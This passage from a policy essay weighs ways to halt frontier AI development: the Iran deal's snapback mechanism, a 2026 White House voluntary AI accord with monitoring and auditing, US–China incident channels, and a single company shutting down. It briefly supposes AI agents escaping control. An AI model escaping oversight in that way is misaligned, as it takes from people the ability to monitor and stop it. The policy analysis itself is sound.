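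The Iran deal also had a good way to prevent waivers. A party could bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Relief therefore needed active agreement to continue, much like an approval that lapses unless renewed. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025 despite opposition from Russia and China.

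But the deal had largely collapsed by then. The United States withdrew in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying, and Iran began exceeding the limits the next year. Supporters of the AI proposal say the collapse had little to do with breakout time. That is true of the technical design, but a treaty that a new government can abandon does not solve the problem of future leaders changing their minds.

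### The White House accord and the US–China dialogue

On 29 September 2026 six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (President Trump's preferred name for AI). The one-page accord is voluntary. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor models during training and use, and to have an internal team and an outside auditor check the controls. A board committee would also review compliance.

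The accord might raise *q* by giving auditors a chance to discover problems. But it sets no fine, and the commitments Crowell & Moring describes do not include stopping. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the accord also doesn't require companies to report incidents to regulators. Since no signatory has promised to give up anything if the others do, the accord leaves *G* unchanged.

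The companies have since accepted some deadlines. On 3 December they agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but they may not be able to tell whether the auditor is any good. When the companies signed the accord, the White House was considering making it binding (Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Doing so could add the penalty that the accord lacks.

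The United States and China also agreed in September to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Both governments promised only to "exchange views" on risks and benefits, according to statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the countries also intended to share good practice in testing models before release, according to the news agency Report.

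An incident channel could help one government warn the other about escaped agents, but it doesn't oblige either to stop them. Lee and Hedlin add that the governments may have little to report, because companies don't yet give them the necessary information. No federal law specifically requires American developers to report safety incidents, and in China several agencies share responsibility for AI.

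When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for cooperation on safety, but Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This agreement limits only one use of AI, and neither side has announced a way to check compliance. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December, but disputes over chip exports remained unresolved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The talks may eventually lead to a verified agreement, but so far they have not changed what either country would gain by continuing its AI work.

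### If one company shut down

Some people who worry about AI think a leading developer should shut down without waiting for an agreement, and say publicly that it can't make the technology safe. A company that gave up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars would be hard to accuse of exaggerating the danger to sell its products. Governments might take the warning more seriously, and rivals could no longer say that nobody was willing to stop.

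The main objection, which Anthropic raised against pausing alone, is that less careful companies would take the lead. Customers, staff and computing power would move to them. Outsiders might also decide that the business was failing and that safety was an excuse for pausing. The company could continue safety research on existing models, but its money would eventually run out.

Whether a shutdown is worthwhile depends on how likely others are to follow. Suppose it would do 100 units of good if it led to a general stop, but 5 units of harm if the others carried on. It would be worthwhile if the chance of a general stop were above about 5 per cent. If the company's continued presence prevented much more harm, so that shutting down alone would do 50 units of harm, the chance would have to be above about 33 per cent.

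The history of biological weapons supports both sides. President Nixon renounced them for the United States in 1969, before any treaty required him to. This helped bring about an international ban, which opened for signature in 1972. But the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing it. Nixon also gave up weapons that his advisers thought had little military use, whereas an AI company would be giving up its main product. A lone shutdown might start negotiations, but governments would still need a way to check that everyone else had stopped.
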